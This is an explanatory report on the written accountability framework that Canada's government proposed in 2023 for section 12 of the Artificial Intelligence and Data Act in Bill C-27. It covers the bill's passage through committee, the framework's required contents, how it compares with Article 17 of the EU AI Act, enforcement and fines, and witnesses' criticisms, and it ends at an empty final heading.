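# The accountability framework requirement in Canada's proposed AIDA amendments

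## How the requirement came into Bill C-27, 2022 to 2023

An accountability framework, as the Canadian government used the term in 2023, was a written document setting out who does what in an organization around an AI system, which policies govern the system's risks and data, and what training staff receive. In November 2023, the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed requiring one from anyone who supplies or operates a general-purpose AI system, such as ChatGPT, or a "high-impact" one, such as a system for hiring or policing. The requirement would have been in section 12 of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which was Part 3 of Bill C-27. The bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, so the requirement never took effect.

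### The bill and its route through Parliament

Champagne tabled Bill C-27, the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022, in June 2022. It combined three proposed statutes: a Consumer Privacy Protection Act to replace the existing privacy rules for business, an act creating a tribunal for privacy cases, and AIDA. BLG's *Canada’s Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (2022), a law-firm guide published that month, explained that the privacy parts were largely a second attempt at a bill from 2020. The AI part was new and covered only the private sector. Section 3, reproduced in Deeth Williams Wall's *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (2023), excluded federal government institutions.

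A Canadian bill gets its first real debate at second reading, when the House of Commons votes on its principle. A committee of MPs then hears witnesses and goes through the text clause by clause, voting on amendments, before the bill returns to the House for final votes and goes to the Senate. Amendments usually appear only at the clause-by-clause stage. Only committee members can move them there, so a minister cannot, as the Liberal MP Francis Drouin reminded colleagues in the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence* (2023) for 28 September. That committee (INDU) received Bill C-27 on 24 April 2023 and began studying it five months later. The Liberals governed without a majority, and in the committee's contested votes that autumn, five Liberals usually voted against six opposition members.

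### What AIDA required in its 2022 form

Sections 6 to 12 of the original text set out the duties, most of which fell on the "person responsible" for an AI system. Section 6 dealt with anonymized data. Under section 7, the person responsible had to assess whether the system was high-impact, a category whose criteria the bill left to later regulations. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright (2023) described this assessment as the threshold for most of the other obligations.

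If the system was high-impact, section 8 required measures to identify, assess and mitigate the risks of harm or biased output. Output was biased if it treated a person adversely and without justification on a ground that the Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits. Section 9 required monitoring of whether people followed the mitigation measures and whether the measures worked. Section 10 required records containing a general description of the measures and the reasons for the section 7 assessment. Section 11 required a plain-language description of the system on a public website.

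At that time, section 12 required the person responsible for a high-impact system to notify the minister, as soon as feasible, if use of the system resulted in material harm or was likely to. It did not concern accountability frameworks, and neither it nor the six sections before it covered staff roles, reporting lines or training. The record-keeping duty in section 10 came closest, but those records concerned measures and reasons. A company could have complied with that duty fully without recording which employee was responsible for acting on a risk, or whether that employee knew how. Regulations might have filled some of these gaps, since section 8 left the content of the mitigation measures to them, but the government had published no draft regulations.

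A second gap was that the bill did not say how organizations working on the same AI system should divide their duties. It treated as "responsible" anyone who, in the course of international or interprovincial trade, designed or developed an AI system, made it available for use or managed its operation. If a tool ranked job applicants, the firm that built it, the vendor that sold it and the employer that ran it could all be persons responsible for it, with the same duties under sections 7 to 9.

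Developers told Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the industry department that sponsored the bill, that they feared being held responsible for what happened to a system after deployment, when it was outside their control (ISED, 2023). In *Government proposals to amend AIDA*, the technology lawyer Barry Sookman (2023) objected more broadly that the bill could apply to every AI actor. Others, including the signatories of a joint letter that OpenMedia circulated in September 2023, objected to how much of AIDA's substance the government had left to future regulation.

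The government first responded in March 2023 by publishing *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*, an explanatory guide without legal force. The guide assigned responsibilities by role. Designers and developers would identify and address risks and document a system's limits, those making a system available would ensure that users understood its restrictions, and those managing its operations would monitor it in use. The guide also listed accountability among six principles for high-impact systems. Organizations would need governance mechanisms to ensure that they met their legal obligations. These mechanisms would include documenting policies, processes and measures in advance.

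The idea behind the later accountability framework is recognizable in that passage, but only as a principle in a guide. The companion document did not amend the bill, and in the spring of 2023 sections 6 to 12 did not require organizations to produce such documentation as a single, maintained document.

### From the minister's appearance to the full text

Champagne was the INDU committee's first witness on 26 September 2023. He told members that his office and department had held more than 300 meetings about the bill, and he announced changes to both the privacy part and AIDA. The committee's *Evidence* (2023) for that day contains five for AIDA:

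- a list of classes of high-impact system;
- separate obligations for general-purpose systems;
- a clearer division of duties between those who develop AI and those who deploy it;
- a stronger role for the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner, an official within ISED;
- closer alignment with the European Union's AI Act and with other advanced economies, by amending key definitions and "clarifying requirements".

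He did not mention an accountability framework in these opening remarks. It appeared a week later under the last item.

The opposition noticed that the proposed amendments had no text. Brian Masse of the New Democratic Party asked whether the committee was hearing amendments or ideas. The chair, Joël Lightbound, replied that amendments normally came at clause-by-clause. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, Champagne offered to send a letter "with more specificity". The next day the government announced a voluntary code of conduct for generative AI. Champagne had not mentioned it to the committee, which strained relations further.

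On 28 September, just after the Privacy Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, finished his opening statement, the Conservative MP Brad Vis moved that the committee order the minister to produce the amendments, with related briefing notes and memos, within five business days. The argument for the motion was that witnesses were about to spend a dozen or more meetings commenting on a bill the government had already said it would change. Ryan Turnbull, a Liberal, answered that the minister had only signalled openness and that there were no finished amendments to hand over. His attempt to adjourn the debate failed by six votes to five, and the motion passed that afternoon, as Tech Newsday's *Champagne squeezed to produce proposed amendments on privacy, AI bills* (2023) reported.

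Champagne replied by letter on 3 October, giving the first description of the accountability framework. (Some commentators date the letter 4 or 5 October, but he gave the 3rd in his own later correspondence.) The letter included no draft legal text, and Champagne said his officials were still working on the amendments with the Department of Justice.

When ISED officials appeared before the committee on 17 October, Rick Perkins, a Conservative, asked how witnesses were supposed to testify "if we can’t see the legal wording", according to IT World Canada's *Opposition still demands full wording of planned federal privacy, AI laws*. He moved to order the drafts of everything the minister had discussed, summon the deputy minister, and halt the study until the government complied. All 11 voting members finally adopted a much narrower version. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry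 and Technology's *Minutes of Proceedings* show that Masse's amendment limited the order to Part 1 of the bill, the privacy part, with a deadline of 20 October. Champagne met the deadline with a letter of that date from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023), which enclosed the privacy drafts but nothing on AI.

Champagne later described an understanding that the committee was willing to wait for the wording of the AIDA amendments until its hearings turned to that part of the bill. Sookman wrote on 12 November that many witnesses who had already appeared wanted to discuss AIDA and complained that they could not assess it without the wording. He thought that amendments arriving in the middle of the hearings would be "too little and too late".

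The full text came on 28 November, eight weeks after the first description. Champagne's letter included the amendments in Annex A and the government's explanation of them in Annex B. The amendments devoted section 12 entirely to the accountability framework and moved the reporting of serious harm into the sections on operating a system.

### The framework as the October letter described it

Several law firms summarized the letter of 3 October for their clients, and on the framework their accounts largely agree. The duty would have applied to "persons conducting regulated activities", in the words of Gowling WLG's *Minister Champagne Provides Details On Proposed Amendments To Canada's Bill C-27* (2023), or to "all actors" conducting them, as Burns, Promislow and colleagues (2023), in *Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry of Canada Releases Proposed Amendments*, put it. The Commissioner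 could have asked to see the document at any time, Norton Rose Fulbright added. The fullest list of contents is in DLA Piper's *AI regulation in Canada* (2023), which gives six elements:

- the roles, responsibilities and reporting structure of everyone who supports making the system available or managing its operations;
- policies and procedures for managing the system's risks;
- policies and procedures on how staff are to report serious incidents involving the system;
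- policies and procedures on the data that the system uses;
- the training that staff must receive, and the materials that go with it;
- any other element that regulations might prescribe.

On DLA Piper's wording, the third element is about internal reporting. "Person" in the Act includes a company, and personnel are to advise the person, meaning their own organization, that something has gone wrong. The November text supports this reading. Burns and colleagues summarized the element as concerning advice to "an individual subject to a serious incident", which suggests a duty to tell victims.

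The requirement's scope was wide. The 2022 bill defined "regulated activity" as either of two kinds of activity carried out in the course of international or interprovincial trade and commerce. The first was processing data relating to human activities, or making it available for use, for the purpose of designing, developing or using an AI system. The second was designing or developing an AI system, making it available for use, or managing its operations. Neither was confined to high-impact systems. Read literally, the October proposal would have required an accountability framework from a company that sold data for training AI, and from the maker of a grammar checker. Yet a week before the letter, Champagne had given the committee grammar checking as one of two examples of AI that the Act would leave alone.

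The list of contents also fitted this group badly. Its first and central element covered the roles of staff who help to supply or run a system. A firm that only prepared training data, or only designed systems for others to release, would have had to write a framework whose main component did not describe its employees. Perhaps the letter was loosely worded. It was a policy statement written while the lawyers were still drafting, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a considered decision to cover everyone. In the November text, the government dropped the term "regulated activity" and tied the duty to suppliers and operators of high-impact and general-purpose systems.

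### The government's reasons

In Annex B, the government explained the new section 12 in four sentences. Its main reason was that the frameworks would make organizations that develop and deploy AI accountable for how they manage risk, including by following data governance standards and demonstrating transparency. A framework would also give an inspector a starting point. Elsewhere in the annex, the government presented the Commissioner's power to demand a framework as a way to check how an organization was complying with the Act.

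Another reason for the requirement was organizational size, as stakeholders had asked for clarity about the responsibilities of organizations "who may have many staff members". Developers had raised a different concern, about which company in a supply chain owes which duty, and the government answered it by replacing the single "person responsible" with separate lists of obligations for different roles. Section 12 addressed responsibility within a company, because a legal obligation on an organization with thousands of employees can belong to the organization without being assigned to anyone in it. The government did not say which stakeholders had asked for this or describe a case in which confusion over internal roles had led to harm, so it is hard to judge how much demand there was for the remedy it chose.

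The government also cited alignment with the EU's AI Act. It put its whole explanation of section 12 under the heading of international alignment, where the October letter had also put the framework. Finally, it pointed out that the burden would be limited because a framework would have to be proportionate to the nature and size of the organization and to the risks of its activities, so a small firm with a low-risk product would not need as much paperwork as a bank.

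## What the amended section 12 would have required

In Annex A to the minister's November letter, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada set out section 12 in six subsections. Two would have required an accountability framework, and two would have given existing systems extra time. The last two covered the framework's contents and the factors to weigh in writing it.

### Who would have needed a framework

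Under subsection 12(1), anyone who made a general-purpose system available or managed its operations would have had to "establish and maintain a written accountability framework". Subsection 12(3) would have placed the same duty on suppliers and operators of high-impact systems.

A general-purpose system was one designed for use, or for adaptation, in many fields and for many purposes, including some that its developers had not contemplated. A system was high-impact if at least one of its intended uses could reasonably fall within a class listed in a schedule to the Act. The government proposed seven classes:

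- employment decisions, including recruitment, pay, promotion and dismissal;
- decisions on whether to provide a service to an individual, which service, at what cost and with what priority;
- the use of biometric information to identify people, except to confirm their identity with their consent, or to assess their behaviour or state of mind;
- the moderation and ranking of content on online platforms, including search engines and social media;
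- health care and emergency services, except for medical devices under the Food and Drugs Act;
- decisions by courts and administrative bodies about the parties before them;
- assistance to police and other peace officers in law enforcement.

Some of these classes were broad. As worded, the services class covered software that set an individual customer's price for a streaming subscription as well as software that rejected a loan application. The government acknowledged in Annex B that risk would vary within a class and expected low-risk uses to need little mitigation, but suppliers and operators of low-risk systems would still have needed a framework. The federal cabinet could also have added, changed or removed classes by regulation, changing the scope of section 12 without a vote in Parliament.

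Both subsections would have applied to a system that was both general-purpose and high-impact, such as a chatbot that its maker also marketed for screening job applicants. Since the required contents were identical, one document would probably have satisfied both subsections.

Section 5.1 limited these rules to systems supplied or used in the course of international or interprovincial trade and commerce. A business that built a system only for its own use could still have been an operator if it used the system in trade across a provincial or national border. Because federal institutions were excluded, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police would not have had to write a framework for a facial recognition system, but the company that sold the system to the force would have.

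Someone who supplied only a machine learning model, the trained component that an AI system uses to make inferences, would not have needed a framework, because section 12 mentioned only systems. The government did not explain why. If the model was meant for a high-impact system, section 9 would have required its first supplier to establish measures on the development data and on the risk of biased output, and to keep records. That supplier would also have had to prepare a model card, an information sheet for customers. The government described the frameworks as a way to hold organizations "involved in developing and deploying AI systems" accountable, which was broader than the duty it drafted.

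Models and systems could also have been hard to tell apart. A company offering a large language model through a chat interface would have been supplying a general-purpose system, but one releasing the same model as a file for others to build on could have argued that it supplied only a model.

The Act would not have covered research before release. The government explained that organizations would not have to demonstrate compliance until they put a system on the market or into use, so a laboratory could have trained and tested a system without an accountability framework. But if the laboratory began to run the unreleased system in its own cross-border business, it would arguably have become an operator.

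After a system's release, section 12 would have applied to more parties than most of the other duties. Sections 7 and 10, which required impact assessments, mitigation measures and testing, applied only to whoever first made a system available. Under section 12, a reseller that had played no part in building a hiring tool would have needed its own accountability framework for it, and so would every customer that ran the tool. The version of the duty in the 3 October letter from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023) was broader still, covering everyone conducting regulated activities.

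### The six elements

Subsection 12(5) listed what a framework had to include. Paragraph (a) required a description of the roles, responsibilities and reporting structure for all personnel who contributed to making the system available or to managing its operations. Job titles would apparently have been enough, since the paragraph did not mention names. In a company that both built and sold a system, "all personnel" could have included engineers, salespeople and support staff. The Act did not define "personnel", so it was unclear whether contractors counted.

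Paragraph (b) would have required policies and procedures for managing the system's risks. Sections 10 and 11 would have set the standard for those policies. Section 10 would have required the first supplier of a high-impact system to establish measures against harm and biased output and to test them, and section 11 would have imposed similar duties on operators. The framework would have recorded how the organization carried out these duties. A reseller would have had neither set of duties, so paragraph (b) would have been its main reason to have a risk policy.

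Paragraph (c) covered policies and procedures on "the data used by the system", whereas sections 7 and 9 referred to data used in *developing* a system or model. The difference in wording suggests that paragraph (c) concerned the data a running system processes, such as applicants' résumés, and perhaps not its training data. The government probably intended a broader scope, because it described the frameworks as a means of upholding data governance standards generally. A regulation could have settled whether paragraph (c) covered training data.

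Paragraph (d) would have required the framework to describe the training that the personnel in paragraph (a) must receive and the training materials. It did not specify the training's subject matter, frequency or minimum length.

Paragraph (e) applied only to operators, who needed policies and procedures for staff to report internally that use of the system had resulted, directly or indirectly, in serious harm, or that mitigation measures were not effective against the risk of such harm. These reports supported a separate duty, because a large organization could hardly act on a problem if the employee who noticed it had no way to report it. An operator with reasonable grounds to suspect either problem had to investigate and, if it confirmed the problem, report to the Commissioner and stop the system until it had fixed the measures.

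The October version of this element applied to everyone with a framework and referred to "serious incidents". The November wording applied to fewer parties but broadened what staff had to report, since a safeguard could be ineffective before anyone was hurt. In October the government had also proposed that operators report serious incidents to both the system's developer and the Commissioner. The November text required a report only to the Commissioner, so a supplier might not have learned of a failure in its own product. The amended Act did not define "serious harm", although the government gave death and bodily harm as examples.

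Finally, paragraph (f) required anything else that regulations might prescribe.

### Size, risk and regulations

Under subsection 12(6), organizations writing or updating a framework would have had to "take into account" the nature and size of their business and the risk of harm or biased output from the system. In Annex B, the government described this as recognition that frameworks "must be proportionate" to those factors. That description differs slightly from the subsection, which covered how an organization made its decision rather than whether the resulting framework was proportionate. A small firm that considered its size and then adopted a bank's 200-page manual would have met the duty to take size into account, but its framework might not have been proportionate.

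The subsection exempted no one. Every framework would have had to include all the elements that applied to its author, so size and risk could have affected the detail but not the list of elements. The subsection also gave no rule for cases where one factor supported more detail and the other less, such as a five-person company selling software that triages emergency patients.

Much of what section 12 required would have depended on regulations. Frameworks would have had to include the listed elements "in accordance with the regulations", and section 37.1 would have allowed those regulations to treat different categories of system differently. The government expected, for instance, that the rules for law enforcement and health care would differ.

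Regulations would also have set the compliance deadline for suppliers and operators of systems already available in cross-border trade when the duty took effect. Subsection 12(2) provided for this deadline for general-purpose systems and subsection 12(4) for high-impact ones, but neither gave a date or a maximum period. Systems introduced later would have had no grace period. The cabinet would have chosen the date the duty took effect, so in November 2023 a company could not work out when it would need a framework.

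### What section 12 left out

Section 12 would have required an organization to describe its reporting structure, but that structure could have ended at any level of management. No senior officer would have had to approve the framework or answer for it.

Organizations would not have had to publish their frameworks or file them routinely. They would have kept the document and produced it if the Commissioner ordered them to. In the merged text of the Act prepared by Deeth Williams Wall, section 18 would also have allowed the minister to order the publication of information related to section 12, except confidential business information. The minister would have used this power case by case, and customers or job applicants would have had no right of their own to see a framework.

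"Maintain" implies keeping the framework current, but the section did not specify how often an organization should review it. The closest thing to a trigger for a review was in sections 8.1 and 10.2, which treated a system as a distinct one after certain changes, such as those that created different risks. A distinct system would presumably have needed a framework that fitted it.

The Act also did not require outside assessment of the accountability framework. Before a general-purpose system first became available, paragraph 7(1)(i) required a qualified third party to assess whether its supplier had complied with paragraphs 7(1)(a) to (h), which dealt with data, risks, testing and labelling of AI output. For high-impact systems, the Act required no routine third-party assessment.

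It was also unclear whether organizations had to follow their own frameworks. Section 12 would have required them to establish and maintain a framework, but it did not use the word "implement". A court might well have read "maintain" to include implementation. Under the literal wording, though, an employer that described a training course but never held it would have had a complete framework. Sections 7 to 11 would still have required testing and mitigation, but not training.

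### An invented example: software that ranks résumés

Suppose a 40-person firm in Halifax sells a tool that ranks résumés, and a retailer with stores across Canada uses it to shortlist applicants. A third company supplied only the tool's model, which it trained solely to match résumés to job descriptions. The tool is a high-impact system because its intended use is recruitment.

The Halifax firm would have had to write a framework as the supplier. The framework might have made a product manager responsible for approving each release, set out how engineers investigate a complaint that the tool ranks women lower, stated what happens to uploaded résumés, and described the training for support staff. For a firm of that size, it could have been a few pages long. It would not have needed the internal reporting procedure in paragraph (e) unless the firm also managed the tool's operations. Whether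 the firm did so might have been disputed if it hosted the tool on its own servers, because the Act did not define managing operations.

The retailer would have needed a second framework for its own staff: the recruiters who use the rankings, the manager who oversees them, and the technical staff who keep the tool running. As the operator, it would also have had to tell recruiters how to report serious harm. But such a tool is most likely to fail by discriminating, and the Act treated biased output separately from harm. A rejected applicant's lost wages could have counted as harm, since the definition included economic loss, but the Act would have given recruiters no test for whether the loss was serious. A careful employer would have told staff to report suspected bias anyway, under its risk policies in paragraph (b).

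The model company would not have had to write a framework, but it would have had to give the Halifax firm a model card and keep records of its data and its measures against bias. If the model undervalued foreign degrees, neither of the two frameworks would have identified who at the model company was responsible for correcting it.

The Halifax firm and the retailer would not have had to exchange their frameworks or make them consistent. The firm would have had to give the retailer an operating manual, which might have prevented some misunderstandings. Still, each company could have written its framework assuming that the other was checking the rankings for bias, even though sections 10 and 11 would have given both of them duties concerning bias.

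### How comparable was the EU's requirement?

The government wrote that section 12 would bring AIDA closer to the EU's AI Act, which "requires a comparable quality management system". The EU had not yet adopted its Act in November 2023, so the government was comparing section 12 with a draft. The current text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 17*, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a documented quality management system that ensures compliance with the Act. Providers are, broadly, the companies that develop such systems or sell them under their own name.

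Article 17 lists 13 aspects that the quality management system must cover. The thirteenth is an accountability framework, which must set out the responsibilities of management and other staff for everything on the list. Section 12 was closer to that item than to Article 17 as a whole. The *Quality management system guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI regulator, also covers the accountability framework in a separate part, after parts on communication, documentation and resource management.

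| | Section 12 of AIDA (November 2023) | Article 17 of the EU AI Act (current text) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Suppliers and operators of high-impact and general-purpose systems | Providers of high-risk systems |
| Staff | Roles, responsibilities and reporting structure | Responsibilities of management and other staff for all listed aspects |
| Data | Data "used by the system" | Every data operation before release, from acquisition to retention |
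| Training | Description of training and materials | Not listed |
| Serious incidents | Operators' procedures for staff to inform the organization | Procedures for reporting under the Act's incident rules |
| Design and testing | Not listed | Procedures for design, development, testing and validation |
| Size of organization | One factor to take into account, with risk | Proportionate implementation, with a minimum level of rigour |

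AIDA dealt with some of these subjects in other sections, so the difference in content is smaller than it appears in the table. For instance, AIDA required testing and record-keeping as separate tasks. Article 17 requires a provider to organize such tasks into one system, including a strategy for regulatory compliance and procedures for managing modifications. The system must also ensure compliance, an aim that section 12 did not state.

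Section 12 would have covered a wider range of organizations than Article 17 does. If the invented résumé tool were on sale in Europe, Article 17 would require a quality management system from the Halifax firm but not from the retailer. The government could reasonably call the two provisions "comparable" in subject, but a company that satisfied section 12 would have met only some of Article 17's requirements, and many Canadian operators would have had a duty that Article 17 does not impose.

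Unlike section 12, the EU rules also make allowances for small firms and financial institutions. Under the European Commission's *Article 63*, small and medium-sized enterprises without partner or linked enterprises may meet certain parts of the requirement in a simplified way. Banks and other financial institutions can satisfy most of Article 17 by following the governance rules that already apply to them. European providers can also consult a technical standard, EN 18286, which the British standards body BSI describes as a possible basis for defining responsibilities and documenting processes. In Canada, regulations would have had to supply that detail.

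Providers do not have to comply with Article 17 yet. The EU postponed its high-risk rules in July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems in Annex III of the EU Act, a list of sensitive uses that includes recruitment. The previous date was 2 August 2026. For high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

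## Enforcement, criticism and the end of the bill, 2023 to 2025

Organizations would have kept their accountability frameworks in their own files, so enforcement of section 12 would normally have begun with a request to see one. If the framework was inadequate, the Commissioner could have given advice and then started an audit. Only the minister could have ordered an organization to correct the problems the audit found.

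### From a request to a binding order

Subsection 13(1) of the amendments from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada would have allowed the Commissioner to order a supplier or operator to provide all or part of its framework. The Commissioner would not have needed to suspect a breach. A company could not have withheld pages as trade secrets, because section 15.2 extended the power to confidential business information. The Commissioner would have had to protect that information but could have shared it with certain other regulators, including the bank regulator, if it might be relevant to laws they enforce.

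A company that considered its system neither high-impact nor general-purpose would have had no framework to give the Commissioner. In that case, section 14 allowed the Commissioner to demand the company's assessment of the system and any relevant information. The Commissioner then had to explain in writing whether the assessment was right, and why. The section did not make this opinion binding, but a company that ignored it would have risked an audit.

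After reading a framework, the Commissioner could have offered guidance or recommended corrections under subsection 13(2), but neither would have bound the company. If the invented Halifax firm had submitted a framework with no reporting structure, it could have rejected a recommendation to add one. However, the omission would have breached subsection 12(5), so the Commissioner would have had grounds to go further. If the Commissioner thought only that a training course was too short, there would have been no such grounds unless regulations set a minimum length.

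Section 15 would have allowed an audit if the Commissioner had reasonable grounds to believe that a company had contravened, or was likely to contravene, sections 6 to 12, the regulations or certain orders, including an order to produce a framework. The Commissioner could have conducted the audit, ordered the company to conduct it, or ordered the company to hire an independent auditor. The company would have paid unless the Commissioner conducted the audit. To carry out an audit, the Commissioner could have entered business premises, copied electronic data and tested the AI system. The minister could have asked the Commissioner to conduct an audit, but the Commissioner would have had to refuse, with written reasons, if there were no reasonable grounds.

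Under section 16, the minister could have ordered an audited company to remedy a contravention or, if compliance was impossible, to stop supplying or operating the system. The minister could therefore have ordered a company to rewrite a defective framework only after an audit. Section 17 would have allowed the minister to halt a high-impact or general-purpose system without an audit, but only if its use created a risk of imminent and serious harm. A poor framework alone would hardly have met that test.

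### Fines and defences

Section 30 made it an offence to contravene any of sections 6 to 12. The government proposed no change to section 30, but its new section 12 would have made failure to keep an accountability framework an offence. The merged text by Deeth Williams Wall gives these maximum fines:

| Offender | Conviction on indictment, the more serious procedure | Summary conviction |
|---|---|---|
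| Organization | $10 million or 3% of gross global revenues, whichever is greater | $5 million or 2% of gross global revenues, whichever is greater |
| Individual | At the court's discretion | $50,000 |

The percentages would have applied to revenues in the financial year before sentencing. On indictment, they would have raised the maximum only for organizations with revenues above about $333 million. A company with revenues of $1 billion would have faced a maximum of $30 million. For a firm with revenues of $6 million, the maximum of $10 million would have exceeded a year's revenue, although a court could have imposed far less. Nobody could have gone to prison for breaching section 12, because the Act reserved prison terms for other offences, such as recklessly supplying a system that was likely to cause serious harm and did cause it.

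An accused could have avoided conviction by proving that it had exercised due diligence to prevent the offence. A good framework might have helped a company prove this against charges under other sections. Jennifer Quaid, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (*Evidence Number 101*, 2023) that courts treat regulators' demands on an industry as the baseline for due diligence. A company charged with failing to test a hiring tool could have pointed to its written risk procedures, but a prosecutor could have replied that the company had not followed them.

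Quaid also told the committee that prosecutors need to know "who did what" inside an organization. Subsection 30(5) would have made their task easier by letting them prove an offence through the act of an unidentified employee, unless the company showed that the employee acted without its knowledge or consent. Prosecutors would still have needed evidence of the act, and a framework's description of roles would have helped them find the right witnesses. Quaid did not connect this point to section 12, but it supports the section better than most of the government's arguments did.

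Section 29 provided for administrative monetary penalties as an alternative to prosecution, and the authorities could not have used both for the same breach. Regulations would have set the amounts and the procedure, and determined which breaches counted as violations and how serious each was. There were no draft regulations, so companies could not tell what administrative penalty, if any, they would face for a missing framework.

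The amendments also left gaps in the offences. Subsection 30(1) did not cover refusal to obey an order under section 13, although the Commissioner could have filed the order in the Federal Court and enforced it there. A separate offence covered obstructing or misleading the minister, anyone acting on the minister's behalf, or an independent auditor. The government did not add the Commissioner to that list, even though it was giving that office its own investigative powers. The offence also applied only to people carrying out a "regulated activity", a term whose definition the amendments deleted. A court might have overcome these problems, but a company that sent the Commissioner a false framework would have had an arguable defence.

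### What witnesses and briefs said about the framework

Little of the debate after November 2023 addressed section 12. Sookman's long critique of the amendments does not discuss it, and neither does the Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2024) submission sent to the INDU committee on 1 March. The phrase "accountability framework" did not always refer to the document. Ignacio Cofone, a law professor at McGill University, used it to describe AIDA as a whole (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence Number 108*, 2024).

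The Canadian Bankers Association's *CBA Recommendations on Bill C‑27 Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* contains the most direct comment on the requirement. The association supported making organizations accountable for their own risk management but warned against overly prescriptive requirements. Its example was the description of roles and reporting structure for all personnel who helped to supply or run a system, and it doubted that the benefits outweighed the added complexity for organizations of any size. This concern is reasonable for a bank in which thousands of employees might use one lending system, but it is weaker if job titles would have been enough, as the wording suggests, because the bank could have described whole groups of staff.

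The bankers welcomed the instruction in subsection 12(6) to consider size and risk. They also wanted exemptions where the framework duplicated or conflicted with existing regulatory expectations, and planned to raise this when the government consulted on regulations. The regulations might not have been able to provide such exemptions, because section 37.1 allowed them to distinguish between categories of AI system but not categories of business.

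Catherine Régis, a law professor at the Université de Montréal, suggested to the INDU committee on 5 February 2024 that the Commissioner be given the power to require corrections to the accountability framework. Subsection 13(2) only allowed the Commissioner to recommend them. The change would have let the Commissioner deal with a defective framework without an audit or the minister's involvement.

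Other proposals related less directly to section 12. Quaid argued that ad hoc demands for information were insufficient and that companies should report regularly in a standard form, so that regulators would learn what was normal in the industry and when to intervene. If this had applied to frameworks, the Commissioner would have received a large number of them, one from every supplier and operator of a high-impact or general-purpose system, including resellers. Cofone warned that one regulator with limited resources could not monitor everything, and he wanted courts to be able to compensate people for harm as well.

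Ashley Casovan proposed that AIDA provide for a designated AI officer, comparing the role to that of privacy officers under British Columbia and Quebec law (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence Number 102*, 2023). Section 12 did not make any senior person answerable for the framework, and such an officer would have filled that gap. Casovan worked for the International Association of Privacy Professionals, which works to professionalize privacy and AI governance, so her organization had a stake in the proposal.

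### Content left to regulations

Sookman objected more broadly that Parliament would be approving a law without knowing its content. The key obligations depended on regulations, and the amendments included no general principles to guide the people writing them. He wrote that the government's explanations in Annex B were helpful but had no legal effect. As an alternative, he pointed to a British AI bill that listed principles for regulators, including that burdens on business should be proportionate to their benefits.

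The government argued in Annex B that using regulations would let it adapt quickly as AI and risk management changed. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the Mila research institute in Montreal, supported this approach and told the committee that an imperfect law with adaptable regulations was better than a long delay. But he estimated that enforcement would not be possible for about two years, and he wanted some initial requirements to apply as soon as the law passed. Rick Perkins, a Conservative MP, replied that Parliament might not return to the subject for five to ten years and that he did not want to give the department "a blank cheque".

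Rachel Curran, Meta's head of public policy in Canada, had almost the opposite complaint to Sookman's. She told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that the amendments committed Canada too early, whereas the 2022 bill had left room to settle details in regulations after international discussions (*Evidence Number 109*, 2024).

Sookman's objection applies to section 12, but less strongly than to some other parts of the Act, because Parliament would have approved the list of subjects a framework had to cover.

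### A Commissioner inside the industry department

Civil-society witnesses and business groups criticized the Commissioner's position within ISED. Ana Brandusescu, an AI governance researcher at McGill, told the INDU committee on 7 December 2023 that a department responsible for both promoting and regulating AI would inevitably favour commercial interests. She wanted the Act redrafted outside ISED. The bankers worried that the department's policy aims could influence enforcement, and the Chamber also called for an independent Commissioner.

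Two days before Brandusescu appeared, the journalist Erica Ifill had told the committee that the Commissioner's powers depended on the minister's discretion. This was a fair description of the 2022 bill, under which the Commissioner assisted the minister and exercised any powers the minister delegated. The amendments gave the Commissioner direct powers to demand frameworks and conduct audits, and required a public annual report on enforcement. The government said the Commissioner could carry out key functions independently while remaining in ISED.

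That addressed only part of the criticism. The minister would still have chosen the Commissioner from among the department's senior officials, and would have exercised the Commissioner's powers whenever the post was vacant. The Commissioner could have delegated audits to ISED employees. Most importantly for section 12, a minister trying to attract investment from a company could have declined to order it to correct its framework, whatever an audit found.

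Quaid suggested a body like the Competition Bureau, Canada's competition regulator, with an independent commissioner and a specialized permanent staff. Régis thought the amendments were an improvement but still wanted more separation from ISED, adequate funding and qualified staff.

### Cost and differences from other countries' law

The technology companies objected mainly to the number of systems AIDA would cover. Nicole Foster of Amazon Web Services told the INDU committee on 7 February 2024 that some risk assessments cost millions of dollars. Amanda Craig of Microsoft said that a restaurant chain's inventory system would face the same requirements as facial recognition. Perkins worried about a seafood company in his riding that used AI to tell scallops from surf clams.

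The seafood company would probably not have needed a framework, because a system designed only to sort shellfish is not general-purpose and its use fell outside the seven high-impact classes. But the restaurant chain in Craig's example could have been an operator required to write a framework if it managed its inventory with a general-purpose system, even though the use was harmless.

For businesses like this, the government relied on proportionality. Besides the size and risk factors in subsection 12(6), it proposed a subsection 33(3) requiring the Commissioner to consider a business's nature and size when enforcing the Act. A restaurant's framework could therefore have been short, but section 30 set no lower maximum fines for small companies.

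The Chamber wanted to limit audits to information needed to check compliance. It said that information requests alone "could be crippling" for companies that rely heavily on AI. It also wanted to remove the Commissioner's power to enter computer systems remotely, which it regarded as a threat to cybersecurity and users' privacy. The amendments allowed remote access to non-public places only for as long as the audit required, and only with the knowledge, but not necessarily the consent, of the owner or person in charge. The Chamber wanted user data and source code excluded if the power remained, but the amendments did not exclude them.

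Sookman, the Chamber and the technology companies also argued that AIDA differed too much from other countries' law. They mainly cited its criminal penalties and its rules on content moderation and general-purpose systems, rather than the accountability framework. Craig cited a comparison by the law firm Osler that listed 11 ways Canada went further than the EU. Céline Castets-Renard, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, considered the approach in the amendments fully compatible with the EU's. The government could at least cite the EU's planned quality management requirement in support of section 12.

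### How the bill ended

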